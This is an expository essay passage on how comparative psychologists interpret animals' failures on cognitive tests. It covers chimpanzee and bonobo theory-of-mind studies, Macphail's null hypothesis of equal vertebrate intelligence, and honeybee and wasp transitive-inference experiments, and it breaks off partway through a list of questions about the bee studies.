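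In *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?*, Call and Tomasello (2008) reviewed 16 kinds of finding about chimpanzees' understanding of perception and knowledge, and ten about their understanding of goals. In one of the findings about goals, chimpanzees gave up sooner when a person was unwilling to give them food than when the person was trying and failing. Call and Tomasello considered the competitive experiments by far the most powerful evidence. Their answer to Premack and Woodruff was "a definite yes" if a theory of mind means understanding others in terms of what they see, know and want, but they thought the answer might be no if it means understanding that others can have false beliefs.

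### Why competition made a difference

Kaminski, Call and Tomasello (2008) describe the observation behind the new experiments. Almost all the negative results had come from laboratories where chimpanzees had to communicate cooperatively with humans, for example by asking for food, while many of the promising observations in the wild were of chimpanzees competing with each other. Wild chimpanzees often compete with stronger rivals for food but seldom meet a helpful stranger they could ask for it. Mistakes are also more serious in competition, because a chimpanzee that reaches for food in front of a dominant may be attacked, whereas one that begs from the wrong person only misses a piece of food.

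But besides adding competition, these experiments used another chimpanzee as the partner instead of a human, and a barrier instead of the masks and buckets, which Hare et al. (2006) regard as arbitrary cues. The experiments with a person in a booth show that a human partner was not the main obstacle. Competition is not necessary either. Grueneisen and colleagues reported in *Children, chimpanzees, and bonobos adjust the visibility of their actions* (2017) that apes made their choices more or less visible depending on whether a partner was cooperating or competing with them, and did particularly well when cooperating. In a 2004 begging experiment, chimpanzees were also much more sensitive to whether a person was watching when the person's body faced them, so that the person could hand over the food.

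Competing for a reward does not guarantee success either. Rapport Munro and colleagues had 15 chimpanzees compete on a touchscreen with a virtual gorilla that always chased dogs and a virtual elephant that always chased rabbits. The chimpanzees did not learn to go for the animal that their competitor would ignore, though this tested whether they understood preferences, which may be harder than understanding what others see. Chimpanzees probably failed the begging tests for a combination of reasons, including an unfamiliar reason to think about seeing and unfamiliar ways of blocking it. Researchers have not determined how much each contributed.

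The revision also created a risk that researchers would accept only the results they like. Hare et al. (2002), in *Do capuchin monkeys know what conspecifics do and do not see*, observed that critics had attributed positive results to simple learning and negative results to unnatural tasks. If critics can always do this, no experiment can show whether an animal has the ability. In the capuchin study, a subordinate that entered at the same time as the dominant went for the hidden food, as a chimpanzee would. When the subordinate had a head start, the preference disappeared, so it had probably been reacting to the dominant's movements. The same control had supported the claim about chimpanzees, so the test could provide evidence for or against the ability.

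### The case that these tests cannot succeed

Povinelli's deeper objection does not depend on flaws in particular experiments. A chimpanzee cannot perceive that another chimpanzee sees something. It can perceive where the other's eyes are, whether they are open, and whether anything stands between them and the food. A chimpanzee might therefore have learned that a rival tends to take food when there is a clear line from its open eyes to the food. It could then leave such food alone without any idea that the rival has visual experiences. Borg (2018), in *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding*, sets out the argument, which some philosophers call Povinelli's Problem, roughly as follows:

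1. An animal can infer another's mental state only from what it can observe, which is the other's behaviour and surroundings.
2. An animal could therefore use the same observations to predict directly what the other will do, without inferring a mental state.
3. Researchers should not credit an animal with reasoning about mental states if a lower-level explanation is possible.
4. Researchers should therefore regard animals as skilled readers of behaviour, and not as readers of minds.

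The third step is close to Morgan's Canon, and someone who rejects the Canon can accept the first two steps and stop there.

Povinelli (2020), in *Can Comparative Psychology Crack its Toughest Nut?*, gives a more general version, which he calls the Asymmetric Dependency Problem. He distinguishes first-order mental states, which represent things an animal can detect with its senses, from higher-order ones, which concern things that nobody can perceive, such as weight, force, belief and knowledge. The dependency is asymmetric because a chimpanzee that reasons about what a rival sees must also represent eyes, faces and barriers, but it can represent them without reasoning about seeing. Povinelli argues that first-order states are enough to explain every result so far, so higher-order ones add nothing to the explanation. Clatterbuck and Sober find a similar argument in Morgan, in which every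 animal with the higher faculty also has the lower one.

Povinelli still holds that chimpanzees have minds, plan ahead and form abstract categories. For example, a chimpanzee that has learned to crack a pecan will know what to do with a walnut. He thinks chimpanzees can similarly recognise a great variety of postures and expressions and predict what follows from each.

Povinelli does not think better controls can solve the problem. For example, a transparent barrier looks different from an opaque one, so a chimpanzee that knows what rivals do behind each kind could treat the two barriers differently. Experimenters need a situation familiar enough for the chimpanzee to know what to do, but not so familiar that it can rely on what it already knows about others' behavior. Povinelli thinks nobody has a principled way to find that balance. He also argues that if researchers count results that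 first-order reasoning could explain as evidence for higher-order thought, they should accept similar observations from the wild too, and then they never needed the experiments.

If Povinelli is right, a chimpanzee that understands seeing is as likely to pass a test as one that only tracks gaze, so neither a pass nor a failure is evidence for one explanation over the other. The fact that chimpanzees begged from a person with a bucket over their head would then be no evidence that chimpanzees lack a concept of seeing.

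### Rules invented after the result

Halina (2015), in *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology*, replies that a hypothesis must agree with the data and must also have passed a severe test, one that would probably have shown the hypothesis to be false if it was. Suppose you weigh a runner before and after a marathon on a scale that registers only changes of a kilogram or more, and it shows no change. This is good evidence that the runner did not lose five kilograms, but no evidence that the runner did not lose half a kilogram, although both claims agree with the reading.

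According to Halina, those who claim that chimpanzees know what others see risked being wrong, because they predicted before the experiment that the chimpanzees would choose the opaque tunnel. If the chimpanzees had chosen otherwise, this would have counted against the claim. Those who claim that chimpanzees follow learned rules took no such risk, because they accept negative results as support and explain positive results by adding a rule that fits them. Halina compares this to a man who shoots at a board and then paints a target around the holes.

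Invented numbers can show how much the timing of a prediction matters. Suppose a chimpanzee that understands seeing would pass each of six different tests 80% of the time. Suppose also that the rule hypothesis does not specify in advance which rules chimpanzees have, and so gives each pass a probability of only 50%. Six passes then multiply the odds in favour of understanding by (0.8 / 0.5)^6, or about 17. After each test, a sceptic can choose a rule that makes the result certain, but many other rules were equally available beforehand and would have predicted something else. If, however, one rule stated in advance makes every pass as probable as understanding does, the six passes leave the odds unchanged.

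The strength of Halina's reply therefore depends on how many separate rules the sceptic needs. A rule about lines of gaze covers the barriers and tunnels quite well. It does not cover the silent door, and to cover the experiments on knowledge it must also include which rival had a line of gaze in the past. A rule that covers all of these begins to look like an understanding of what others have perceived. So part of the disagreement is about how much an animal must be able to do with such knowledge before it counts as having a concept of seeing.

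Halina's account also has a weakness, which she acknowledges in a note. Negative results can count against a hypothesis only if researchers publish them, and journals prefer positive results. Each unpublished failure makes the published successes look more impressive than they are.

Halina thinks that sceptics who propose another explanation should provide some independent evidence for it. She accepts that Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli's early criticism met this standard, because researchers already knew that subordinate chimpanzees react to dominant ones. Borg describes a good example from research on people. Adults were slower to report that a room contained three dots if a figure on the screen could see only two of them, which suggested that they could not help considering the figure's view. Heyes then replaced the figure with an arrow and found the same delay. Since nobody supposes that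 adults think an arrow can see, this was evidence that the figure had merely directed their attention. The result does not show that chimpanzees react similarly, but a similar experiment could test whether they do.

Call and Tomasello object that Povinelli's argument would also deny human infants any understanding of others, because researchers base many of the chimpanzee tests on studies of infants. But infants grow up into people who can say that they are thinking about what others see. This gives us a reason to expect some early form of the ability in infants that we do not have for chimpanzees, which weakens the objection. Still, the objection shows that failing to rule out learned rules does not by itself establish that an animal is using them.

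### Bonobos that point for an ignorant partner

In *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, Townrow and Krupenye (2025) tested three male bonobos, Nyota, Kanzi and Teco, on communicating with a cooperative human, the setting in which the early chimpanzees had failed. A bonobo watched an experimenter hide food under one of three cups while its partner, a second person, sat across the table. In some trials the partner could watch through a window in a barrier, and in others the barrier was opaque. The experimenters then removed the barrier, and for ten seconds the partner looked at the cups and wondered aloud where the food was. The bonobo got the food if its partner found it.

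Each bonobo had 24 trials with a partner who had seen the food and 24 with a partner who had not. The odds that a bonobo would point were about 70% lower when the partner knew where the food was (95% confidence interval 33% to 88% lower). The bonobos also pointed sooner for an ignorant partner, and usually at the right cup. In a further test, Nyota pointed more for an ignorant partner than when no partner was present, so he was not just reaching for the food.

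Three months later, Tibor Tauzin, who has studied pointing in apes and infants, objected in a letter, *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes* (2025), that the task was not new to the bonobos. They had first gone through training trials in which the partner saw the food, found it and handed it over whether or not they pointed. They could have learned from these trials that pointing was unnecessary, and continued not to point in the similar trials with a window. When the barrier was opaque and they did not point, the partner found the food only a third of the time, so they had a reason to point whether or not they recognized the partner's ignorance. They may also have learned long before that pointing at food gets people to hand it over.

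Townrow and Krupenye found no sign that the bonobos learned during the test, which counts against the idea that they gradually worked out when pointing earned a reward. This does not rule out habits formed earlier in life or during the training trials. Tauzin prefers tasks in which an animal has to change its behaviour without practice. He and his colleagues ran such a task with more apes and found that the apes could adjust how they pointed but did not do so to inform an ignorant partner, whereas human infants did.

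That result is itself a failure to find an ability, so the usual doubts apply. A task new enough to exclude learning may also be too strange for an able ape to understand, and the bonobos may have needed the training trials to find out that their partner was trying to help. Only three bonobos took part, which is enough to show that some apes behave like this but not enough to tell us much about how common it is. The findings also fit a 2012 field experiment in which wild chimpanzees gave more alarm calls about a snake when group members nearby had not seen it.

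In a second letter, *Informing does not require attributing ignorance*, Royka and Santos (2025) raise a narrower point. They praise the experiment but doubt that it shows bonobos representing ignorance. A bonobo might register when its partner is aware of the food, and point whenever it hasn't registered this, without thinking of the partner as ignorant. In *Reply to Royka and Santos*, Townrow and Krupenye (2025) explain that they had wanted to find out whether apes can represent ignorance or only states like knowledge. These two pairs disagree much less than Call and Tomasello and their critics did in 2002, since both credit the bonobos with keeping track of what a partner has seen.

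### False beliefs and the goggles test

The evidence that chimpanzees do not understand false beliefs also consists of failures. In Hare's 2001 experiments, a dominant chimpanzee sometimes saw where the food was but did not see the experimenters move it. A subordinate that understood this should have known exactly where the dominant would go, and so done better than against a dominant that had seen nothing, but it did no better. In a game with buckets, six-year-old children took a rival's false belief into account, while chimpanzees treated a misinformed rival the same as an ignorant one.

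These failures are more convincing than most, because the same chimpanzees in the same setting did distinguish a rival that knew from one that did not. They evidently followed the task, wanted the food and paid attention to what the rival saw. But Povinelli and Eddy's chimpanzees had also passed one condition of their test, and the conclusion about seeing still did not last. In 2016 Christopher Krupenye and colleagues filmed apes' eyes and reported that they looked in advance at the place where a mistaken person would search. Tomasello doubts that this shows an understanding of belief, because an animal can look in the right direction without using what it knows to choose an action. Great apes have so far consistently failed tests of understanding belief that require an action.

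An experiment with goggles might answer Povinelli's objection about seeing. A chimpanzee would try on two pairs of goggles in different colours. Both would look opaque from outside, but the chimpanzee could see through only one of them. It would then meet people wearing the goggles. Because it would never have watched anyone else wear them, it could not have learned a rule about how wearers behave, and would have to draw on its own experience of seeing. Infants of 18 months have passed a similar test with blindfolds. Povinelli's team tried the test on chimpanzees, using buckets with opaque or see-through visors, and the chimpanzees failed. When Heyes suggested an experiment to settle the matter, Zentall replied in *What can we learn from the absence of evidence?* (1998) that apes with a theory of mind might still fail it, because it also requires reasoning not directly related to theory of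 mind.

In 2019 Fumihiro Kano and colleagues used this idea in a false-belief test. Apes first learned close up that a screen was either opaque or see-through, though both kinds looked the same from a distance. They then watched a film in which an object moved while a person stood behind such a screen. Only the apes that had learned the screen was opaque looked towards the place where the person would wrongly expect the object to be. This result is hard to explain by rules learned from watching others, although the test also relies on where apes look.

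Researchers now largely agree that chimpanzees adjust their behaviour to what others can see and have recently seen. Povinelli himself writes that everyone agrees animals act as if they were sensitive to such things. The experiments have not settled whether chimpanzees have a concept of seeing, or whether they understand that others can be wrong, and no one should have taken the failures of the 1990s to settle either question.

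## Macphail's claim that vertebrates do not differ in intelligence

Sceptics about chimpanzees wanted proof that an animal has an ability, whereas Euan Macphail, a psychologist at the University of York, wanted proof that species differ in intelligence. In 1982 he published a review of decades of learning experiments on fish, reptiles, birds and mammals, and concluded that nobody had yet demonstrated such a difference among vertebrates other than humans.

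Experimenters had seen some species do better than others, but Macphail (1987) argued in *The comparative psychology of intelligence* that each difference might come from "contextual variables", which affect performance through perception, motivation or movement. A goldfish might fail a problem that a rat solves because the food interests it less, or because the response is awkward for a fish.

In 1981, for example, researchers reported that pigeons did worse than rats in a radial maze, where an animal collects food from the ends of several arms and wastes time if it returns to one it has emptied. Macphail suspected that a contextual variable was responsible. In 1985, other experimenters made what he called relatively minor changes to the maze and the training, and their pigeons did as well as the 1981 rats.

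Timothy Johnston, one of about thirty researchers who commented on Macphail's article, did not think the changes were minor. The pigeons had needed up to 200 training trials and coloured cards as landmarks, and rats need neither. He preferred a 1986 experiment in which pigeons flew between perches instead of walking down alleys, and matched rats without special training. Johnston concluded that a pigeon's memory is adapted to the way pigeons feed, and Macphail that pigeons simply have good spatial memory, but on either account the 1981 maze experiment had underestimated that memory.

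### A presumption of equality

Macphail's null hypothesis is that there are "no differences, either quantitative or qualitative, among the intellects of nonhuman vertebrates". A difference is quantitative if two species can solve the same problems but one solves them less well, and qualitative if one species has a mechanism that the other lacks. He had already defended the hypothesis in *Vertebrate Intelligence* (1985), where he found no convincing support for the rival view that learning mechanisms are adapted to particular ways of life and so cannot properly be compared.

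James Kalat, another of the commentators, pointed out that Macphail's null hypothesis contradicts the more usual presumption, that an animal lacks an ability until someone shows otherwise. Suppose that researchers give rats and goldfish the same kind of problem:

| What researchers have seen | If they presume each ability absent | If they presume species equal |
|---|---|---|
| Rats pass and nobody has tested goldfish | Goldfish lack the ability | Goldfish are no different from rats |
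| Rats pass and goldfish fail one version | Goldfish lack the ability | A contextual variable may explain the failure |
| Neither species passes any version | Neither has the ability | Neither has the ability |

Macphail did not rate animals' intelligence especially highly. He proposed that associative learning may be the core of intelligence in all vertebrates except humans, because all of them need to detect what causes what. On his view a chimpanzee is no more intelligent than a pigeon, and he had cited Epstein's box-pushing pigeons in support.

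Macphail conceded that there was still far too little evidence to adopt with confidence the null hypothesis that non-human vertebrates do not differ in intellect. Yet he listed it among his conclusions. Juan Delius, who studied pigeons, called this the "tobacco company trap", after the argument that cigarettes do not affect health because nobody has proved that they do.

Delius was right, and Macphail had warned others about the same mistake. A survey that finds no difference is good evidence of equality only if it would probably have found a difference had there been one. Macphail had paid little attention to experiments on problem solving, because hardly any compared species. Andreas Elepfandt, another commentator, estimated that researchers had rigorously tested fewer than 1% of vertebrate species. Macphail himself suggested that psychologists might have missed differences by using tasks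 that animals can solve by associative learning alone.

### Why humans were the exception

Macphail thought it thoroughly implausible that humans and other animals have equal intellects. He suggested that humans share the general intelligence of other vertebrates but also have an inborn device for acquiring language, which makes them better at solving all kinds of problems. His test for language was grammar. Apes had learned symbols for many objects and actions, but he thought they might only have associated each symbol with what it stood for. No training programme had convinced most psychologists that an animal could form sentences. Until one did, he wrote, researchers should assume that animals cannot acquire language.

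Kalat noticed that Macphail presumed that goldfish and chimpanzees are equally intelligent but that chimpanzees and humans are not. Edmund Fantino thought that something must be seriously wrong with an argument that put chimpanzees and dolphins in the same class as goldfish. Macphail replied that he was going by the evidence, since humans master grammar and other animals have not. He asked which contextual variables anyone should vary to teach a dolphin differential calculus.

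This is a fair reply for apes. Several teams had spent years trying to teach them language by different methods, which is the kind of search Macphail demanded before anyone declared an ability absent. The reply is weaker for most other vertebrates, because nobody had tried to teach them language.

### Bitterman's systematic variation

An experimenter cannot rule out hunger as the cause of a difference between species by making them equally hungry, because nobody can say what it would mean for a goldfish to be as hungry as a rat. The comparative psychologist M. E. Bitterman proposed systematic variation instead. The experimenter gives the species that failed the same problem at several levels of hunger. If it fails at all of them, and the other species succeeds over a wide range, hunger is not a good explanation. The experimenter then varies the reward, the stimuli, the required response and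 the training in the same way, and accepts a difference in intellect only if the species fails under every variation.

Systematic variation can provide stronger evidence that an ability is absent than testing more animals on one version of a task. Suppose that researchers who put the probability of an ability at 50% test ten animals on each of five versions, and that each version independently has a 50% chance of being unsuitable. If all fifty animals fail, the estimate falls to about 3%, whereas a hundred failures on a single such version would leave it at 33%. The estimate would fall much less if the versions shared a flaw, as five visual tasks might for an animal that relies on smell.

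The method takes a lot of time, and Macphail noted that researchers had rarely used it. Teachers still recommend it (e.g. Abramson, 2023, *Research Methods in Comparative Psychology*).

Some of Bitterman's best-known comparisons involved reversal learning. An animal first learns which of two choices brings food. The experimenter then switches the food to the other choice, and switches it again each time the animal adjusts. Rats almost always get better at adjusting as the switches continue, but Bitterman reported that goldfish never did. Turtles improved when the two choices differed in position, but not when they differed in appearance. Bitterman (1965) concluded in *The Evolution of Intelligence* that the intelligence of animals from fish to monkeys differs in kind and not only in degree.

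Macphail later withdrew the claim that goldfish never improve. Comparing how quickly an animal learns a reversal with how quickly it learned the original problem should cancel out differences in hunger or eyesight, but in fish even this ratio depends on how the experimenter delivers the food. Pigeons showed a similar effect in a 1966 experiment, in which some chose between a red and a green key and others between food trays lit red and green. The birds that chose between trays did slightly worse on the original problem but made far fewer errors on the reversals.

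One difference between rats and pigeons has held up a little better. If the reward switches once, halfway through every session, pigeons start changing their choice before the switch and keep making some of the old choices after it. They seem to rely on the time or the number of trials, though going by what has just earned food would work better. *Reversal Learning in Rats (Rattus norvegicus) and Pigeons (Columba livia)* reports that pigeons made very similar errors when the choices differed in position rather than appearance, and its subtitle describes the difference from rats as qualitative. The difference has therefore survived one variation in procedure, but Bitterman's method requires many more.

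### Goldfish and smaller rewards

Macphail discussed another of Bitterman's comparisons. In 1942 Crespi reported what happened when rats that had been running along an alley for 256 food pellets were switched to 16. They soon ran more slowly than rats that had received 16 all along, an overreaction that psychologists call successive negative contrast. In 1967 Lowes and Bitterman cut the reward of goldfish from 40 worms to 4, and the fish swam as fast as before. Goldfish that only ever got 4 worms swam more slowly than those that got 40, so the number of worms did matter to them. Bitterman argued that rats expect a particular reward and are disappointed, whereas fish learn only to make a response in a situation, without expecting anything.

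Bitterman's own later work refuted this explanation. He trained goldfish to nose a target that showed, for example, a horizontal line on red or a vertical line on green. Some of the fish then learned that only one of the two lines brought food. When these fish later had to choose between the colours, they learned faster if the rewarded colour had appeared with the rewarded line. They had evidently linked each colour with its line, so they could learn that two stimuli go together and not only which response to make.

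The fish still had not overreacted to a smaller reward. Macphail thought a contextual variable might explain this, because rats do not always overreact either. Rats switched from a strong to a weak sugar solution do not show the effect in an alley, but they do when the experimenter measures their drinking. Young rats showed a large effect with milk but only a marginal one with pellets.

Bitterman replied that no competent experiment had found the effect in goldfish, although experimenters had tried pellets, live worms and liquid food and had measured several responses. Toads and painted turtles had given similar results, while monkeys, chimpanzees and two marsupial species overreacted as rats do. He suggested that the mechanism evolved in a reptilian ancestor of birds and mammals. Macphail answered that goldfish might find it harder to distinguish the after-effects of different rewards, but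 admitted that the range of foods already tried made this less plausible.

Bitterman seems to have the stronger argument about behaviour, because the goldfish's failure persisted through many of the variations his method requires. It is less clear whether the failure shows a difference in intelligence, since Bitterman himself allowed that whatever goldfish lack might not be a learning mechanism.

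### Whether any result could refute the claim

Fantino called Macphail's null hypothesis "almost inviolate in principle". Some variable always remains untested, so a defender can say that nobody has yet tried the right version of the task. Patricia Goldman-Rakic and Todd Preuss added that the rule favors findings of similarity. When one species does worse, researchers change the task until it does well and then conclude that the species are equal, even though it may be solving the new version in a different way. They wanted claims of similarity to meet the same standard as claims of difference.

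Macphail accepted that a defender of his hypothesis could, logically, always blame an animal's failure on an unknown variable. But he said this had not generally happened, because later experiments had usually made the reported difference disappear. He asked only for positive evidence of a difference, meaning repeated failures as experimenters systematically varied the conditions. He also cited humans as proof that evidence can overturn the hypothesis.

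The evidence Macphail asked for is hard to publish. In *Overcoming contextual variables, negative results, and Macphail's null hypothesis*, Thomas describes giving rats 300 five-trial problems in which the odd object was always rewarded. The rats did better than chance on the second trial of a new problem but stayed at chance on the first. They could evidently see or smell the objects, wanted the reward and quickly learned which object was rewarded, but they showed no sign of using oddity as a rule. A journal rejected the study, and one reviewer and the editor mentioned its negative results.

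Macphail explained away these rats' poor performance too, suggesting that they found it easier to learn which particular object was rewarded than to notice which was the odd one. But here, at least, he also proposed a test that could count against his view. If each set of objects appeared only once, oddity would be the only useful clue, and he said that failure on this task would significantly strengthen the case that rats cannot use it.

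Macphail's definition of intelligence also protects his hypothesis, though less obviously. He counted only abilities that help an animal with problems in general. He would call a songbird and another bird equally intelligent if they did equally well on laboratory tasks, even if only the songbird could learn songs. Johnston called this circular. Macphail replied that song learning would count if it helped with anything else, which researchers can test. Even so, readers told that a frog is as intelligent as a monkey will probably take this to mean more than Macphail did.

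### The evidence from birds

Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, argue that later research, especially on birds, has overturned the claim. Much of their case rests on four tasks:

| Task | Groups with members that succeed | Animals that fail or may use a simpler strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Finding food carried behind screens inside a container | Great apes, crow family, parrots | Four species of lemur, ring doves |
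| Finding food under one of two cups after the cups swap places | Primates, parrots | Cats, dogs, wolves, pigs, goats, dolphins, bears |
| Working out that food is in the second cup because the first is empty | Great apes, crow family, parrots, some capuchins | Rats, golden hamsters, tree shrews, squirrel monkeys |
| Choosing a hidden sample from the jar with the better proportion of rewards | Great apes, kea | Capuchins |

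Macphail's contemporaries Mackintosh, Wilson and colleagues (1985) wrote in *Differences in Mechanisms of Intelligence Among Vertebrates* that much research had failed to convince sceptics because it relied on a single kind of task to rank very different species. The evidence from birds is better in this respect because similar groups succeed on several tasks.

Bastos and Taylor also argue that contextual variables should be harder to control the more distantly two species are related, so if these variables explained the differences in performance, distant relatives should differ most. Apes, crows and parrots instead perform similarly and outperform some of their closer relatives. This is a good reply to someone who blames unspecified contextual variables, but the traits that affect performance need not follow ancestry. Apes, crows and parrots might all watch a person's hands closely, for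 instance, while dogs and pigs rely more on their noses.

The first task provides stronger evidence because it has a positive control: lemurs and ring doves pass a simpler version in which they see where someone hides the food. The pigeons with the lit food trays call for some caution, because the apparatus affected their performance on reversals much more than on the original problem. But a defender of equal intelligence now has to explain why a contextual variable would impair performance only on the harder version, and why it would do so in lemurs and doves but not in apes and parrots. A quantitative difference among these animals is the more likely explanation. Bastos and Taylor think it is unclear whether researchers have tested enough to say whether there are also qualitative differences.

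They also reject the idea that associative learning explains all intelligent behaviour. In one of their examples, ravens that had looked through a peephole later hid food faster when they heard another raven behind an open peephole, much as they did when they could see the other bird. This weakens Macphail's case less than they suggest, because in 1987 he offered associative learning as a possible core of animal intelligence and expressly denied that all learning consists of it.

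Bastos and Taylor agree with Macphail that researchers often cannot tell why an animal failed, and they think it is often impossible to rule out every contextual variable by varying it. They recommend using positive controls, which they call baseline tasks, and paying closer attention to the kinds of errors animals make. They also recommend Bayesian statistics, which can distinguish evidence that an ability is absent from a lack of data.

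Excusing every failure is as uninformative as trusting every failure, because neither policy takes into account how the experimenters ran the test. In terms of Bayes' rule, excusing every failure means assuming that a capable animal was certain to fail, so no failure changes the odds that the animal has the ability. If we instead trust every failure, we assume that a capable animal could not have failed, and the first failure rules the ability out.

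Researchers can do better by testing possible reasons for an animal's failure, as Sarah Jelbert and her colleagues did with New Caledonian crows. In one test of self-control, an animal repeatedly finds food in one place, then watches a person move it to another and has to search there. The crows did badly, and the team suspected that they were not used to following human hands. After the team trained crows to track hands, they did about as well as great apes. If the trained crows had still failed, unfamiliarity with hands would no longer have been a good explanation.

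## Honeybees and the case for a real cognitive limit

Macphail wanted repeated failures under varied conditions before he would accept that an animal lacks an ability. Honeybees are a good species to judge by that standard because they have failed the same reasoning task with both visual cues and odors.

The task tests transitive inference, or working out how two things are related from how each is related to others. *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* gives the example of a child who hears that Alice is taller than Betty and that Betty is taller than Carol, and then has to say whether Alice or Carol is taller. The psychologist Jean Piaget assumed that children could not solve such problems until about age seven. Bryant and Trabasso suspected that younger children might understand the logic but forget the statements. So they trained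 children extensively on pairs of rods of different lengths, and used five rods instead of three.

The test uses five items because an animal can pass a three-item version without any inference, since choosing A always brings food and choosing C never does. The animal learns four neighbouring pairs, A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E. Choosing B brings food against C but not against A, and choosing D brings food against E but not against C. The experimenter then offers B and D together for the first time. An animal that has arranged all five items in order should choose B, while one that has learned only how often each item brings food should have no preference. Researchers have reported a preference for B in pigeons, rats, monkeys, chimpanzees and some fish.

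### Why an animal might choose B without reasoning

B and D bring food equally often only if the animal tries them equally often. Once an animal knows that A always brings food, it will rarely try B in that pair, so it rarely chooses B without getting food. It may take longer to learn to avoid D when C is the alternative, because C is unreliable. The animal could then prefer B because B has brought food on a larger share of tries. But if training ends with the pair D and E, D is the last item to have brought food, and an animal that relies on its latest experience will lean towards D.

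Both problems arose in a 2004 study by Benard and Giurfa, *A Test of Transitive Inferences in Free-Flying Honeybees*, which trained 32 bees to fly into a Y-shaped maze. A black-and-white pattern hung at the end of each arm, and one of the two held a drop of sugar solution. In the first experiment, 12 bees made 40 visits in a row for each pair of patterns. They learned each pair in turn, but in reminder trials just before the test they reliably chose the rewarded pattern only in the last pair. Given C and D, they mostly chose D, which was wrong. Given B and D, they favoured D in their first choices but chose the two about equally over the whole test.

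Benard and Giurfa also calculated the ratio of how often the bees had chosen each pattern when it was rewarded to how often they had chosen it when it was not. The ratio was 1.68 for B and 1.23 for D, so the bees' reward history favoured B while their latest experience favoured D. These opposite influences may explain why the bees chose B and D equally often. To weaken the effect of the last pair, the researchers trained 12 other bees in blocks of only ten visits, but these bees never properly learned the pairs. The researchers called the problem circular, because bees learned the pairs only in long blocks, and after long blocks the last pair dominated their choices.

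### Five odours and a strapped-in bee

In *Honey bees rely on associative stimulus strength after training*, Giurfa, Lee and Macri (2025) controlled the rewards completely by holding 211 bees in small tubes, so the bees could not choose where to go. A hungry bee extends its proboscis, or tongue, when sugar solution touches its antennae, and it soon does the same for an odour that regularly comes just before the sugar. They trained the bees with five odours. In each pair, the winning odour began two seconds before the sugar. The losing odour came after the sugar, which teaches a bee that the odour does not predict sugar. Each bee had six trials with each odour of each pair, 48 in all, so B and D had the same number of wins and losses.

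At the end, the experimenters presented each odour without sugar and recorded whether the bee extended its proboscis. About half the bees in the first two rows of the table had the order reversed, so that E always won and A always lost.

| Order of training | Bees | Responses in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Along the series, from A and B to D and E | 87 | Strongest to the odour that always won, weakest to the one that always lost, similar for B, C and D |
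| C and D, D and E, A and B, B and C | 81 | Strongest to the odour that always won, similar for B and D; C was lower if it had lost in the last pair and higher if it had won |
| All four pairs mixed | 43 | Strongest to A, weakest to E, similar for B and D, higher for C |

Giurfa and colleagues conclude that the bees chose according to the strength of the associations they had learned, giving extra weight to the most recent ones. They suggest that honeybees' memory may be too limited for transitive inference.

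### Wasps that passed and fish that did both

Paper wasps have brains about the same size as honeybees' but appear to pass the test of transitive inference. Tibbetts, Agudelo and colleagues (2019), in *Transitive inference in Polistes paper wasps*, trained 40 wasps of two species with five colours. Each wasp walked in a small box with a different colour at each end, and the floor gave it a mild electric shock except near the correct colour. The wasps learned one pair a day for four days. On the fifth day, after a short reminder of each pair, an experimenter who did not know how a wasp had been trained offered it B and D with the shock switched off. The wasps preferred B, whichever end of the series they had learned last, so their latest experience does not explain the result.

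Giurfa and colleagues object that the wasps moved freely during training and that nobody measured how long they spent near B and D when each was safe and when it was not. The wasps' record might therefore have favoured B, as the bees' record did in the maze. The objection is reasonable, but nobody has shown that the record did favour B. Also, unlike the bees, the wasps remembered their first pair as well on the fifth day as on the first.

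Experiments on a fish show how much training can matter. Bonin and Bshary (2023), in *In the absence of extensive initial training, cleaner wrasse Labroides dimidiatus fail*, tested 19 cleaner wrasses, the species from the mirror experiments. They predicted failure, because a wrasse can see how large a rival is and has no need to infer its rank. Every fish learned every pair, but during the test they did no better than chance on the two middle pairs, and only 8 of the 19 chose B over D on the first trial. In another team's experiment, four wrasses with more extensive training all chose correctly on the first trial, and each was right in at least 10 of 12 trials.

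### A limit of memory or an unnatural task

Giurfa and colleagues connect the bees' failure to the way they forage. A honeybee usually keeps to one kind of flower as long as it provides food, and replaces the memory of that flower when it moves to another. It therefore seldom needs to hold several competing memories of food at once, as the task requires. Benard and Giurfa considered whether transitive inference might be irrelevant to a bee's life, but noted that it could help a bee rank patches of the same flower by how much nectar they produce.

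Both explanations could be true, since a species may have a limited memory because its way of life never required a better one. But if honeybees cannot keep four overlapping pairs in memory at all, they should fail whatever the pairs are about, whereas if they fail because the task is unlike foraging, they might pass when the items are places. Menzel (2009), in *Serial Position Learning in Honeybees*, notes that honeybees learn the order of things in space and time as they fly between the nest and food, so they can remember some kinds of series. Giurfa and colleagues suggest repeating their experiment with electric shock instead of sugar, in case the limit applies only to memories of food.

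Tibbetts and colleagues think the wasps succeeded because of their social life, since wasp queens compete for rank and honeybee workers do not. Their results only partly support this. They had expected *Polistes dominula*, which often nests in large groups, to do better than *Polistes metricus*, which nests alone or in pairs, but the two species did about equally well.

### What a credible limit requires

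Howard and Barron argue that researchers can overcome the three obstacles to studying cognitive limits: uninformative null results, faulty methods and journals' preference for positive findings. The failures described in earlier sections suggest six questions about the honeybees that bear on the first two obstacles.

1. Could the bees smell the odours, and did they want the sugar? They did, because they responded most to the odour that always won. This is a positive control, like the laser spots that baboons touched on their hands but not on their faces.

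2. Did the bees still know the pairs when they took the test? Checks after each block showed that the first four groups had learned each pair. But by the final test, the bees that had trained along the series responded about equally to B, C and D, and the mixed group responded more to C than to B, the opposite of what it had learned. An animal cannot combine facts that it no longer has. The failure is therefore weak evidence that bees cannot reason in this way, though it is better evidence that their memory is limited.

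3. Would a bee capable of transitive inference have shown it in this test? Perhaps not, because the experimenters presented one odour at a time. A bee in training never met A and B as alternatives. It only found that one odour came before sugar and another after it, and later that the second odour now came before sugar. It is not clear why even a good reasoner would conclude from this that A ranks above B. The final test also measured how readily a bee responded to each odour, not which of two it would choose. The researchers gained control over the rewards but lost the comparisons on which the inference depends.

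4. Does the failure persist when experimenters vary the task, as Bitterman's systematic variation requires? Honeybees have failed with patterns and with odours, flying freely and strapped in, and with long blocks, short blocks and mixed pairs. But every version used sugar, and none continued until the bees knew all four pairs at once. The strapped-in bees had their 48 trials six minutes apart, which takes about five hours, whereas the wasps had a day for each pair.

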